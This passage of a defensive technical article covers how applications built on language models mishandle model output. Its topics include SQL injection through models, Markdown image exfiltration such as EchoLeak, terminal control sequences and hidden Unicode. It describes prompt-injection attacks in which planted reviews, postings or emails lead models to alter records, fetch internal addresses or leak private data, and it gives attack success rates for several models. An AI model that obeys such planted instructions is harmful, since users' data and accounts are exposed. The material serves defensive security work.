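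To see how well PickleFuzzer searched, Applegate and Kellas had an experienced researcher examine the same code by hand for about 60 hours. The researcher and the tool each found 14 discrepancies, ten of them the same, for a total of 18. If the two searches were independent, that overlap would suggest about 20 in all (14 × 14 / 10), but both probably found the easy ones first, so the true number may well be higher. Two of the four that PickleFuzzer missed required very large integers, and the other two depended on how a stated length related to the size of the whole program. The tool also generates only well-formed programs, so it wouldn't find disagreements about malformed input like those in Zoom.

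Python's developers had fixed six of the 14 discrepancies by the time the paper appeared. Fixing some of the others required checks that the developers didn't consider worthwhile. Without a specification, it was often unclear which implementation should change.

### Rejecting ambiguous input

The simplest remedy for the lamp order is to reject it. Bishop Fox recommends that parsers treat repeated names as fatal errors and report an error for any number they can't represent exactly. The application can then ask the model to write the order again.

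A recogniser for a fixed set of fields can easily detect a repeated field, because it only has to track which fields have already appeared. For the lamp order, there are four possibilities: neither field, the item, the quantity, or both. If an object may contain any names, the recogniser has to store every earlier name and compare each new one with them, which puts the language beyond the deterministic context-free class. A narrow schema therefore makes this check easier as well as safer.

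The check has to happen before any service acts. If only billing rejects repeated names and shipping works independently, the customer receives ten lamps and no bill. Ali and Smith warn more generally that strict parsers can create differentials unless every parser in the system uses the same criterion. A shared check at the entrance avoids this if it accepts only strings that all the later parsers read alike. For parsers P₁ to Pₙ, those strings form the set

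A = { w : P₁(w) = P₂(w) = ... = Pₙ(w) }

Developers usually cannot compute A for real parsers, but they can choose a language that very likely lies inside it. For example, the check could accept only objects with known, unrepeated field names in plain letters, no comments, and integers below 2⁵³. A tolerant parser at the input would work against this because its repairs add another interpretation of the text.

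### Parsing once and writing the value afresh

Within a single program, the best remedy is to parse the output once and pass the resulting record to every function that needs it. The shared parser may still be wrong, but any check will examine the same value that the program later uses. It is risky to check the parsed value and then forward the original text, as the first service did in Bishop Fox's demonstration. Developers understandably do this because the original text is already available and writing new text from the record takes time.

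Separate services can't share a record in memory, so one has to send the other some text. Canonical re-serialisation means writing this text afresh from the checked record, in a single fixed form. Each field appears once, in a set order, and numbers always use the same notation. If billing reads the lamp order as one lamp, it sends shipping an object with a single quantity of 1. The customer may have wanted ten, but the bill and the parcel will match. Let C be the function that writes the canonical text. The method works if

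Q(C(v)) = v, for every acceptable value v and every later parser Q

When a name is repeated, some JSON libraries write out different data from what they return to the program. Bishop Fox found a C++ library that looked up one value for a repeated name but wrote both pairs back into the text. A Java library returned the first value when a program read the field but wrote the last one when it saved the object. A developer can avoid both problems by copying the checked fields into a new record and writing that instead of the parsed object.

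Rewriting also fails if it copies an unchecked part of the input. Zoom's server parsed each message and wrote a new one for the recipient, but the malformed character passed through unchanged. Rewriting can also fail when two programs use different canonical forms. In a 2020 flaw in F5 network equipment, a front-end server and a back-end server both converted web addresses to a standard form, but only the back end removed certain parts after a semicolon. The front end therefore approved an address that the back end read as a different one.

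Parsers can agree on a wrong value. If the first parser rounds the order number 9007199254740993, every service that reads the canonical text will get the wrong number. Developers can prevent this by sending long identifiers as strings. Rewriting the text also invalidates a digital signature on the original, so a program has to verify the signature before rewriting, or the sender has to sign the canonical form.

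### Testing parsers against each other

Where two parsers have to read the same text, a team can apply PickleFuzzer's method to its own services. The team also has to compare the returned values, because both parsers accept the lamp order without an error. Kallus and Smith (2023) make the same point about URL parsers in *dippy_gram*. Earlier tools of this kind checked only whether the programs reported success or failure, while theirs also compares the output.

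A useful first test needs only a few inputs, including a repeated name, an integer above 2⁵³, a comment and some text after the closing brace. Bishop Fox advises teams to list all the parsers in their system before they look for differences between them. Teams should repeat the tests whenever they update a library, since a new version can change how a parser reads unusual input. Testing can't prove that two parsers always agree, so the system still needs a strict check where the output enters it.

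### Where to parse again

Even in a program that parses once, an earlier check may stop covering a value. Brady and Smith's PAPI (provenance-aware parse insertion), presented at LangSec, finds where this happens by analysing the source code. It records which inputs each function changes, then follows the calls between functions so that unchanged values keep their validation status.

Suppose the shop accepts at most 10 lamps per order, and the program has checked an order for 10. Logging the order doesn't change the quantity, so the next function doesn't have to check it again. But if another function rounds the quantity up to fill boxes of six, it becomes 12 and exceeds the limit, so the program should check the order again after rounding.

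Inherited status covers only what the original check established. If the first function checked only that the text was valid JSON, a later function that needs a valid order still has to apply the schema. The rule about unchanged values also applies only within a service. When billing sends the order to shipping as text, shipping has to parse that text itself, and its parser may read the same bytes differently.

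## What injection means when the model writes the whole statement

Two programs can read a string identically and still do something with it that no developer intended. *LangSec revisited* (Poll, 2018) distinguishes processing flaws from forwarding flaws. The regular expression that kept vLLM busy for five minutes is a processing flaw. In a forwarding flaw, an application passes input to another system, such as a database or a browser, which correctly carries out something harmful. The database has no bug, but the application has given outsiders more access to it than the developer intended.

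Attackers often find forwarding flaws more convenient than processing flaws. A processing flaw usually lets them trigger some accidental behaviour in one version of one program, while a forwarding flaw lets them use the ordinary features of a database or operating system. Poll observed that LangSec researchers had concentrated on parser bugs, and warned that removing them all would leave forwarding flaws in place.

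### Joining strings as careless unparsing

Most databases take instructions in SQL, a language for describing which records to read or change. Many applications unparse their queries by string concatenation, which joins fixed pieces of SQL to a value from outside. The developer may intend a comparison between a column and a number, but the code only joins characters and never checks that the database will parse them as that comparison. If the value doesn't have the expected form, the text may parse as something different, as with LangChain's writing functions.

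Programmers long tried to prevent injection by escaping, which means adding characters such as backslashes so that the database treats a quotation mark as ordinary text. PHP, a language for web applications, once had a setting that escaped all incoming data automatically. But the right escaping depends on where the text is going. The same text may end up in a query, a file path or a web page, and its destination often isn't known when it arrives. PHP's developers removed the setting in 2012. An application that escapes a model's answer before the destination is known has the same problem.

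### One slot in a fixed query

Consider a hotel site with a fixed query that has one slot. A model fills the slot after reading the guest's request:

```
SELECT name FROM hotels WHERE city = 7 AND stars = [value]
```

The model writes 4 for a guest who wants a four-star hotel. For a guest who would also accept five stars, it may write "4 OR stars = 5". SQL groups AND before OR, so the database reads the condition as (city = 7 AND stars = 4) OR (stars = 5) and adds the five-star hotels of every other city to the results. The value changed the query as an SQL injection would, even though nobody attacked the site. Escaping quotation marks wouldn't have helped, because the value contains none.

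Most research on injection tries to prevent it, and Buro and Mastroeni, in *Abstract Code Injection*, note that few papers take on the harder problem of defining it. Su and Wassermann (2006), in *The Essence of Command Injection Attacks in Web Applications*, gave the first formal definition. It uses the parse tree, which has the whole statement at the top, branches for its parts, and single words and symbols as leaves. Let G be the grammar of SQL, and let U be the set of grammatical units that the developer lets an input form, such as numbers and names. A query is an injection attack if

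1. it is valid under G, and
2. at least one input does not make up exactly the leaves below a single node whose type is in U.

The value 4 passes because it fills only a number node. The smallest node that contains all of "4 OR stars = 5" is the entire condition, which also contains text the developer wrote, so the input is not confined to its slot.

Su and Wassermann turned the definition into a checker called SqlCheck. The application puts a marker at each end of every input before joining the strings. SqlCheck then parses the result with an extended grammar, in which a pair of markers may surround only a unit from U. In tests on the PHP versions of five web applications, it blocked all 18,424 attacks and allowed all 3,824 legitimate requests, taking about three milliseconds per query. The results for the Java versions were the same. The attacks came from another research group's collection,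 so nobody had designed them to defeat SqlCheck.

Ray and Ligatti argued in *Defining Code-injection Attacks* (2012) that SqlCheck uses the wrong test. The value top_rating() is a complete unit, so SqlCheck accepts it if U includes function calls, yet it makes the database run a function that an outsider chose. SqlCheck can also raise false alarms. If an application joins a user's file name and file extension into one quoted string, neither input fills the whole string, so SqlCheck reports an attack even though the user supplied only data.

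Their alternative uses closed values, which are fully evaluated terms without variables, such as 4 or 'Paris'. Any symbol outside a closed value counts as code, and an injection occurs when at least one untrusted symbol serves as code.

| Value in the slot | Forms one permitted unit? | Contains code? |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Yes | No |
| 4 OR stars = 5 | No | Yes |
| top_rating() | Only if U includes function calls | Yes |

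### A query with no template

Many assistants don't use a template. The guest types "four or five stars in Lyon, cheapest first", and the model writes the entire query.

Su and Wassermann assume that the fixed parts of a query express the programmer's intentions. When a model writes the whole query, there are no fixed parts, and the query is a single input. If U includes complete statements, every valid query passes, even one that deletes the hotels table, and if it doesn't, every query counts as an attack.

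Ray and Ligatti's definition fails in the same way, and the outcome depends on which symbols count as injected. Their main version counts only symbols that the program copies from untrusted input. A model computes each token instead of copying it, so nothing in its query counts as injected, even if the query repeats an attacker's words exactly. Their broader version counts every symbol that the program computes from untrusted data, so if the prompt contains any untrusted text, every keyword the model writes is an injection.

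Ray and Ligatti note that some programs inject code under the definition, but their developers expect this and don't consider it harmful. A program that translates one programming language into another puts its users' code into its output by design, and the database tool phpMyAdmin lets its users enter whole queries. A model that turns English into SQL is also a translator, so calling its query "injected" no longer helps the application decide whether to run it.

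### What could replace the template

One option is to compare the query with the user's request. This would catch a query that the model wrote because of a planted hotel review. But a request in English has no agreed parse tree, so a person or another model has to judge whether the two match, and either can be wrong. The user may also be the attacker. If a guest asks for everybody's email address, a query that returns them all matches the request and passes the check.

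Ray and Ligatti's notion of code interference suggests a more exact version of this test. It treats the user's request r as trusted and the retrieved text d as untrusted, and requires that changing d never changes the code in the query. If m is the model and code(q) is the sequence of code symbols in the query q, then

code(m(r, d)) = code(m(r, d′)), for any two retrieved texts d and d′

Nobody can test every possible text, but an application can guarantee the property by having the model write the query before it receives any retrieved text. The drawback is that the model can't use the results of one query to write the next.

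Another option is to define a permitted sublanguage of SQL, such as read-only queries, and reject everything outside it. This is the usual LangSec approach, and it does not require knowing anyone's intentions. However, it does not check who caused a query, so a hostile review may still lead the model to write any query the sublanguage permits.

The application can also consider the authority of everyone whose text may have influenced the query. If A(i) is the set of queries that person i may run, the application accepts only queries in

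A(1) ∩ A(2) ∩ ... ∩ A(n)

This addresses the confused deputy problem, in which an outsider tricks a program into using authority the outsider lacks. But it is hard to know who influenced the query. An application that assumes every text in the prompt influenced it will suffer from label creep, where security labels become more restrictive than necessary.

Here is how the three tests treat four cases, if the sublanguage allows all queries that only read:

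| Case | User's request | Sublanguage | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| A guest asks for their own bookings, and the model reads them | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| A guest asks for all guests' email addresses, and the model reads them | Accept | Accept | Reject |
| A guest asks about breakfast, but a planted review makes the model read the guest's bookings | Reject | Accept | Reject |
| A guest asks for their own bookings while a harmless review is in the prompt | Accept | Accept | Reject |

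The authority test catches both harmful cases but raises a false alarm in the last one, unless the application can show that the review had no effect. This test comes closest to describing what is wrong with an attack. In practice, developers can restrict every query to the user's own permissions and to a sublanguage, and keep retrieved text away from the model while it writes the query.

### Prompt-to-SQL injection

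Pedro, Carreira and colleagues (2023) carried out the first study of SQL injection through a model, *From Prompt Injections to SQL Injection Attacks*. They built a job site with a chatbot that used LangChain and GPT-3.5. The chatbot's database account could read and change every table, so the model was the only safeguard.

With LangChain's default prompt, a user could ask in plain English to change or reveal other people's records, and the model wrote the SQL to do it. Adding rules to the prompt did not reliably prevent this. The researchers also placed hostile text in a job posting, which the chatbot read when another user asked about jobs. In one version the chatbot reported that there were no jobs, and in another it changed a user's email address. They ran each of their seven attacks 30 times, and every run succeeded except for the false report about jobs, which worked in 60% of runs on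 a chatbot that could issue several queries.

The email attack needed a second query after the model had read the posting, so it was impossible on the simpler chatbot, which wrote its only query before it saw any data. The false report still worked on that chatbot, but neither definition of injection covers it, because the hostile text affected only the answer, not the query.

Pedro and colleagues then tested four defences on an online bookshop:

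| Defence | Attacks stopped (of 7) | Added time |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only database account | 4 | Negligible |
| Rewriting queries to cover only the user's own records | 2 | 1.9 ms |
| Putting the user's own records in the prompt beforehand | 2 | 0.7 ms |
| A second model that inspects query results | 2 | About 400 ms |

No single defence stopped all seven attacks. A read-only account, query rewriting and the second model together stopped them all, but the second model is open to prompt injection.

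The attack prompts are now mostly of historical interest. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (2026), in *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation*, tried similar techniques on newer models without success. They didn't try to improve the prompts, so newer models may still be vulnerable to new techniques. The application still has the same weakness. If its database account can delete every table, the only safeguard is the model not writing a statement that does so.

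### Eight classes of web attack

In August 2026 Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian sorted the traditional web attacks that can pass through a model into eight classes. They argue that the model usually carries an attacker's influence to a component that trusts what the model writes, rather than creating the flaw itself. They found documented examples of five classes and constructed scenarios for the other three by analogy.

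| Class | What goes wrong | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | A database runs a harmful query that the model wrote | Documented |
| Cross-site scripting | A browser runs a script in the model's answer | Documented |
| Template injection | Software that fills in page templates runs the model's output as template code | Documented |
| Command injection | A tool puts the model's output into an operating-system command | Documented |
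| Insecure direct object reference | An application looks up a record without checking who may see it | Documented |
| Cross-site request forgery | A hostile page makes a logged-in browser write to an assistant's memory | Constructed |
| XML external entity | An XML parser opens a file or address named in the model's XML | Constructed |
| Server-side request forgery | A server fetches an internal address on an outsider's behalf | Constructed |

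Not all eight classes are injection, so they need different remedies. In the documented object reference case, a shop's chatbot passed an order number to a lookup function and revealed another customer's address. The order number was a closed value that fitted its slot exactly, so the query would not have counted as injection under either formal definition. The shop had failed to check who was asking. In the request forgery scenario, the attacker writes to the assistant's memory without any help from the model, which only reads the false entry later.

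Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting from Injection to Interaction*, link the risks of language model applications to CWE, a public catalogue of software weaknesses. They match improper output handling to the entries for unsafe deserialisation and faulty escaping, which is careless unparsing. CWE now has a separate entry for prompt injection.

### The TicketOracle experiment

Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian tested server-side request forgery on TicketOracle, a concert ticket site they built for the purpose. Its assistant has one tool, which fetches any web address the model gives it. The tool can reach the site's administrative interface, which outsiders can't reach because it accepts requests only from its own machine.

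In four scenarios, the attacker asks the assistant directly to test whether an internal service is running, read user records, delete a record, or make a change through an address that returns an empty reply. In the fifth, the attacker puts the instruction in a concert review, and the assistant reads it when another user asks about the concert. The researchers ran ten trials of each scenario on each of seven models in April 2026. Without any protective rules in the prompt, the attacks succeeded this often:

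| Model | Four direct scenarios (of 40) | Planted review (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 40 | 6 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 37 | 0 |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 36 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 17 | 0 |
| GPT-oss 120B | 13 | 5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 0 |

The application was the same throughout, so the choice of model matters. But each set of ten trials took place in a single conversation, where an early refusal or success may affect later trials, so the set is weaker evidence than ten separate conversations would be. The results are also weak evidence about SQL, since the attacker supplied a finished address and the model only had to pass it on.

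Listing the permitted addresses in the prompt stopped all the direct attacks but not all the planted ones, and the tool itself would still have fetched any address. The researchers recommend that the application accept only the identifier of a known concert and build the address itself. The model then cannot specify the address of the administrative interface, whatever an attacker writes.

### Parameterised queries and other remedies

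A parameterised query applies the same principle to SQL. The application sends the database a statement with placeholders, and supplies the values separately:

```
SELECT name FROM hotels WHERE city = ? AND stars = ?
```

The database parses the statement before it uses the values, so no value can change the parse tree. If the model supplies "4 OR stars = 5", the database treats it as one odd value, not as a new condition. Poll points out that this reduces both the power the application exposes and the amount of parsing at run time. But placeholders restrict only the values, not the rest of the statement, which the model can also control if it writes the whole statement.

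To let guests ask for four or five stars, the developer can have the model describe the query as data:

```
{"city": 7, "stars": [4, 5], "sort": "price"}
```

After checking this object against a schema, the application's unparser writes the SQL:

```
SELECT name FROM hotels WHERE city = ? AND stars IN (?, ?) ORDER BY price
```

Placeholders carry the numbers but can't normally stand for column names, so the unparser looks up "price" in a short list and writes its own copy of the name. The model never writes an operator, which removes the confusion between AND and OR. The developer's code again supplies every keyword, so the definitions of injection apply as before. The model can request only queries that the object can describe, and the developer has to do more work to support each new kind of question.

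The unparser still has to be correct. Poll recommends using types (labels that a programming language attaches to data) to separate SQL from ordinary text and checked values from unchecked ones. The compiler can then reject a program that mixes them.

A stricter design gives the model a list of stored queries, and the model selects one by name and supplies the values. People can review every statement in advance. This suits a hotel desk that gets the same twenty questions every day, but not an analyst who needs a new query each time. It's also safe only if the stored queries are, because a stored procedure that joins strings internally makes injection possible again.

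With a read-only account, the database refuses any attempt to change data, even when the model writes the whole query. But the account doesn't stop the model from reading other people's records. Pedro and colleagues treat permissions as applying to whole tables, but PostgreSQL, the database they used, can also restrict access to individual rows and columns. The application then has to tell the database which user is asking, in a way that the model's query can't override.

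Row restrictions have an advantage over the query rewriting that Pedro and colleagues tested, because the database applies them to the query it has parsed itself. Their rewriter replaces each sensitive table in the query with a subquery that returns only the current user's records. It needs its own SQL parser, and if that parser interprets a query differently from PostgreSQL, the rewriter may miss a table.

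### JunId and static detection

Static analysis looks for careless unparsing in source code before the program runs. The analyser works out what strings the program could send to the database. For the hotel site's first query, the result is an incomplete sentence, with fixed text and a gap for the value. The analyser then intersects two languages, valid SQL and the set of all strings that match the fixed text. *Syntax Repair as Language Intersection* (2025) treats ordinary parsing as the special case in which the second language contains only one string.

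The intersection of a context-free language and a regular one is always context-free, and an algorithm can compute it. The intersection of two context-free languages may not be context-free, and *A Complete Refinement Procedure for Regular Separability of Context-Free Languages* (2014) notes that no algorithm can decide in general whether two such languages share any string.

Eric Alata and Pierre-François Gimenez presented JunId, a faster algorithm for incomplete sentences, at LangSec in 2026. They prove that it is asymptotically optimal, which means that no algorithm's running time can grow more slowly as the problem gets larger. They checked their proofs with Coq, a program that verifies mathematical arguments. The calculation was already possible without JunId, but the added speed matters because an analyser may have to repeat it for every query in a large program.

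The intersection describes every way to fill the gap. The analyser can search it for a value that doesn't form a single permitted unit. If the program doesn't filter the input, such a value almost certainly exists. Ray and Ligatti proved, for a simplified version of SQL, that any application that always copies an untrusted input unchanged into a valid query is open to injection. The calculation is more informative when the program filters the input first. If the filter accepts only digits, every possible value is a number, and the analyser can rule out injection.

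Ray and Ligatti also proved that no static analyser can detect injection exactly in all programs, so any real tool will miss some flaws or raise some false alarms. When a model writes the whole statement, the gap covers all of it and the intersection is all of SQL, which gives the analyser no information.

Alata and Gimenez also present a general algorithm for intersecting context-free and regular languages. A developer who has defined a permitted sublanguage could use it to intersect that sublanguage with the set of all strings that contain the name of the payments table. If the intersection is empty, no permitted query can name that table.

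## Model output in browsers, Markdown viewers and terminals

Even when a model's reply goes only to a person, software has to interpret it before anyone can read it. A browser parses HTML and may run scripts, a Markdown viewer may send network requests, and a terminal acts on control characters. If the display software works correctly but does something with the model's text that the developer never intended, the application has a forwarding flaw.

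LangSec's advice to grant an input as little power as possible therefore applies to displays too. Most displays grant far more than a chat answer needs:

| Display | Language it reads | Power the language grants | Power a chat answer needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser | HTML, including scripts | Run programs with the page's authority, send requests, show forms | Text, headings, lists |
| Markdown viewer | Markdown, sometimes with HTML inside | Load images, create links, and anything the embedded HTML allows | Text, headings, lists, code, a few links |
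| Terminal | Text mixed with control sequences | Move the cursor, erase text, imitate a prompt | Text and line breaks |

### From a reply to a running script

In cross-site scripting, an attacker's script runs in another person's browser as part of a site that person trusts. Suppose a hotel site's assistant summarises guest reviews, and an attacker posts a review with instructions to add HTML containing a script to the summary. If the model follows them and the application inserts the summary into the page as HTML, a visitor's browser parses it and runs the script with the page's full authority. The script can then read whatever the visitor sees and make bookings in the visitor's name.

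Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian distinguish three forms of cross-site scripting. In a reflected attack, the script runs as soon as the reply appears in the chat. In a stored attack, the application saves the reply, perhaps as a support ticket, and the script runs when somebody else opens it. In a DOM-based attack, code already on the page inserts the reply with an unsafe function. The stored form can do more damage, because the person who opens the ticket may be an employee with wider permissions than a guest.

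In a documented reflected attack on DeepSeek's chat interface, a script in the model's reply could read the user's login token. The prompt contained the script only in encoded form, so searching the prompt for scripts would have found nothing. The application therefore has to protect the point where the reply enters the page.

Deleting script tags from the reply isn't enough, because HTML also has attributes that run code when an event occurs. If a page inserts the reply through innerHTML, the usual property for adding HTML, browsers run code in those attributes but not in script tags, so a filter that removes only the tags leaves the dangerous code in place.

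### Escaping for four positions

An application that needs only plain text can escape the reply, so that the browser displays every character instead of interpreting it. The correct escaping depends on where in the page the text goes. Suppose a programming tutor writes "a<b", with the quotation marks. Without escaping, the browser takes `<b` as the start of a tag for bold type, and some of the answer disappears even though nobody attacked the site. The same five characters need a different form in each position:

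| Position in the page | Escaped form |
|---|---|
| Text of an element | `"a&lt;b"` |
| Attribute in double quotation marks | `&quot;a&lt;b&quot;` |
| Parameter in a web address | `%22a%3Cb%22` |
| String inside a script | `\"a\u003Cb\"` |

Let c be a position, e the escaping function for it, and P the parser that reads text there. Escaping works if

P_c(e_c(v)) = v, for every value v

A single cleaning step at the model boundary cannot work for every position, because no one function e satisfies this condition in all of them. The browser reads `&lt;` as a less-than sign in element text, but as four literal characters in a script string. JavaScript's escape for the same sign, `\u003C`, appears literally in element text.

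PHP's abandoned automatic escaping feature, magic quotes, failed for this reason. It put backslashes before quotation marks, which suited some databases but means nothing in HTML. A guest called O'Brien could appear on a web page as O\'Brien, while a hostile tag without quotation marks passed through unchanged.

Contextual auto-escaping leaves the choice of escaping function to the template engine, which parses the developer's HTML, determines the position of each slot and applies the matching function. Go's standard HTML template library works this way. Like a parameterised query, this only works when the developer writes the fixed structure, so it does not protect a page that the model writes in full.

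Even with a template, escaping can't make every value safe. If a slot takes a complete web address, the address can use a scheme (the part before the colon) that makes the browser run code when someone follows the link. Such an address contains no character that needs escaping, so the application must also check that the scheme is one it allows, such as https.

### Images that carry data out

Full escaping prevents cross-site scripting but also removes formatting, and developers of chat applications usually want headings and lists. Most models write these in Markdown, a notation in which asterisks mark emphasis and hash signs mark headings. A viewer converts the Markdown into HTML. Markdown traditionally allows HTML inside the text, and a viewer that passes this HTML through unchanged makes cross-site scripting possible again. According to a guide by cloudstreet-dev, most modern viewers disable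 this pass-through by default.

Images are harder to deal with, because they're an ordinary part of Markdown:

```
![Map of Lyon](https://maps.example/lyon.png?zoom=3)
```

The viewer renders this line as an image, and the browser immediately requests its address. The request sends the server everything after the question mark, in this case the zoom level. A planted review could lead the model to write the address of an attacker's server instead, with private text from the prompt in place of the zoom level. No script runs, the Markdown is valid, and the server may still return a real map.

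If the model can freely choose k characters of an image address from a set of 64, those characters carry 6k bits. 200 characters therefore carry 1,200 bits, or 150 bytes, enough for a password or the details of a booking. Limiting the address length reduces the amount of data per image, but one answer can contain many images.

A grammar for image addresses doesn't stop them from leaking private data, because a zoom level and a digit from a guest's card number look the same. Only the digit's origin makes it private. The application can instead control who receives the data by restricting which addresses the viewer loads. If the viewer loads only n fixed addresses, each image request carries at most log₂ n bits, or 3 bits for eight pictures. If the application's own server hosts all eight, no outsider receives those bits.

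The programmer Simon Willison has collected many such cases and, in *45 posts tagged "exfiltration-attacks"*, calls the technique Markdown exfiltration. Willison calls the underlying danger the "lethal trifecta", meaning a system that combines access to private data, exposure to hostile text and a way to send data out. A viewer that loads remote images provides a way to send data out even if the assistant has no tools.

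Other parts of an application can open the same channel. cloudstreet-dev points out that many interfaces turn a bare address into a link, which leaks data if the user clicks it, and that some programs fetch remote images when a user exports a conversation as a PDF. While an answer is streaming, the viewer may request an image as soon as its address is complete, before a check at the end of the answer can block it.

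### EchoLeak and later cases

In January 2025 the security group Aim Labs reported a leak of this kind in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a user's emails and files. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) describes the attack. An outsider sends the user an email with hidden instructions. When the user later asks Copilot a question, Copilot retrieves the email together with internal documents, and the instructions lead it to put private details into an image address. The user's program then loads the image and sends the details out. Aim Labs called the flaw "zero-click" because the user doesn't have to click anything. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) rates it 9.3 out of 10, or critical.

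*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reports that the attack got past a classifier for hostile prompts, a filter that recognised fewer kinds of Markdown link than the viewer did, and a browser policy that trusted a Microsoft service able to fetch outside addresses. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, so customers had nothing to install. It published the advisory on June 11 and reported no evidence that anyone had used the attack against customers.

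Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection causing concrete data theft from a production system. That overstates the evidence, since the known leak was the researchers' own demonstration. The technique wasn't new either. Willison (2025) described it as an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. EchoLeak is better evidence that a known display flaw had reached a major office product.

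Reddy and Gujral also argue that schema validation can't reliably stop prompt injection, because natural language has no fixed structure. The email's text has no fixed structure, but an image address has one. A viewer that loaded no external images would have prevented the automatic leak however the attacker worded the email. A link would still have leaked data if the user clicked it.

Similar problems continued in 2026. Willison reports that Ayush Paul found a hole in the data-leak protections of Claude's tool for fetching web pages. Like an image viewer's requests, the tool's requests could carry private data to an outside server. In May, Microsoft published another advisory for Copilot, *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026). The title describes only the effect, so it doesn't show whether image addresses were again the cause.

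### Control sequences in terminals

Many programmers use assistants in a terminal, a text window for typing commands and reading their results. A terminal receives the text to display and the instructions for displaying it in one stream, which is another case of in-band signalling. Most instructions are sequences that begin with the escape character, number 27 in the character table. According to MITRE, which maintains the CWE catalogue, these sequences can change colours, move the cursor, clear the screen and create fake prompts, and in some terminals they can run code.

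Embrace The Red's *Terminal DiLLMa* shows that a model's reply can contain working control sequences. Some terminals ran code as a result, though most of those tested had protection against this. Another sequence made the macOS Terminal look up a domain name, which can carry data out in the name itself, much as an image request does.

These sequences are especially dangerous when a person has to approve an action. Suppose an assistant asks for permission to delete a folder whose name contains sequences that erase the name from the screen and print another. The person approves deleting the folder shown on the screen, but the program deletes a different one.

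Trail of Bits' *Deceiving users with ANSI terminal codes in MCP* (2025) describes a related trick with tools connected through MCP, a common standard for linking models to outside software. A hostile tool's description can include control sequences that hide part of the text from the user but not from the model. Trail of Bits found that version 0.2.76 of Claude Code, Anthropic's command-line assistant, didn't filter these sequences.

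The remedy is simpler than for HTML, because a terminal answer needs only printable characters, line breaks and perhaps tabs. That is a regular language, so the application can check it one character at a time. It can display every other control character as a visible code, for example `^[` for the escape character. Embrace The Red recommends this as the default. The check should also forbid a lone carriage return, which moves the cursor to the start of the line and lets later text overwrite earlier text. If the developer wants colours, the application can add them after the check.

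A program must check for control characters after it parses any JSON. JSON forbids a raw escape character inside a string but allows `\u001b`, which the parser converts into that character. A program that checks only the unparsed text will miss it.

### Characters that a person can't see

Unicode includes some invisible characters. HackerDNA's *OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026)* explains that attackers use zero-width characters, variation selectors and a block of "tag" characters to get instructions past a human reviewer. The tag characters correspond to ordinary letters and punctuation, so they can spell out whole sentences that most displays don't show.

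If V(s) is what a person sees when a program displays the string s, there are strings s and t for which

s ≠ t, but V(s) = V(t)

A parser differential can arise between a person and a program when the person sees something different on the screen from what the program reads in the underlying text. A reply might contain two file names that look identical but refer to different files. A user might copy a harmless-looking answer into another assistant, which then reads an instruction hidden in it.

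Deleting all invisible characters would damage legitimate text. Persian uses a zero-width character inside many words, family emoji use another to join their parts, and the flag emoji for England, Scotland and Wales contain tag characters. The developer therefore has to choose the permitted characters for each field. A file name or internal identifier can often use a short list, and the application can reject everything else. In prose, the application can allow invisible characters where a writing system or standard emoji needs them, and show the rest as visible codes. When a person has to approve an action, the screen should show every hidden character in the action's arguments.

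### Comparing the remedies for web pages

A chat application that wants formatting can define a small subset of Markdown and convert each reply as follows:

1. Parse the reply into a tree of headings, paragraphs, links and so on.
2. Keep only the kinds of node on a short list, and turn everything else into plain text.
3. Write new HTML from the tree, with the correct escaping for each position.

The restriction in step 2 is essential because under CommonMark, a widely used Markdown specification, every string is a valid document, so a recogniser for full Markdown would never reject anything. Step 3 does the same job as the unparser that writes SQL from a checked object, since the developer's code supplies every tag. A filter that deletes dangerous parts of the original text and forwards the rest is weaker, because the viewer parses the text again and may recognise a notation that the filter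 missed.

Trusted Types, a browser feature, helps developers find places where they forgot to use the safe path. When a page turns it on, the browser rejects ordinary strings passed to APIs such as innerHTML and accepts only special objects, which the application creates through functions the developer declared. A reviewer can then examine those few functions instead of the whole program. But the browser doesn't check what those functions do, so if one of them returns the model's text unchanged, the page is as vulnerable as before.

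A content security policy is a list, sent with the page, of what the browser may load and run. This one allows scripts and images only from the site's own server and also turns on Trusted Types:

```
Content-Security-Policy: script-src 'self'; img-src 'self';
  require-trusted-types-for 'script'
```

The policy still applies when the application's own checks fail, but it permits whole servers. If a permitted server forwards requests to other addresses, private data can leave through it, as happened with EchoLeak. An image proxy, which many sites use to hide their visitors' network addresses, has the same weakness if it fetches any address the model supplies. The policy also doesn't stop a user from following an ordinary link.

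Limits on remote addresses deal with the leak directly. For example, the model can write "photo 3" and the application can look up the address in its own list, so the model never writes an address. This suits a hotel site with its own photographs, but a research assistant has to link to pages that nobody listed in advance. At best, it can show the full address and let the user decide whether to follow the link.

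| Remedy | Scripts | Automatic image requests | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contextual auto-escaping | Stops them in template slots | Stops them in text slots | Slots that hold a complete address |
| Small Markdown subset, rewritten from a tree | Stops them | Stops them if the subset has no images | Any links in the subset |
| Trusted Types | Blocks unapproved strings | No effect | Mistakes in the approved functions |
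| Content security policy | Blocks most of them | Limits them to listed servers | Clicked links, and listed servers that forward requests |
| Limits on remote addresses | No effect on scripts in HTML | Stops requests to strangers | Whatever a permitted server passes on |

For most chat applications, the Markdown subset without remote images is the best main defence, because it removes both powers before the reply reaches the browser. The content security policy and Trusted Types take little work to add to a new application and catch some of the remaining mistakes. Adding them to an old application can take much longer, since existing pages may depend on scripts and functions that the new rules forbid.

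### The OWASP and CWE entries

OWASP's *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* defines the risk as "insufficient validation, sanitization, and handling of the outputs generated by large language models" before other components receive them. It recommends treating the model like any other user, escaping its output for each destination and setting a strict content security policy.

The entry is LLM10 in the current edition, which OWASP (2026) published on August 3. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) reports that the entry now explicitly covers terminals that interpret control sequences and viewers that automatically load outside resources. According to *OWASP LLM Top 10* (2026) by Respan, a company that tests AI agents, the entry also covers insecure code written by assistants, while a separate entry covers output that is simply wrong.

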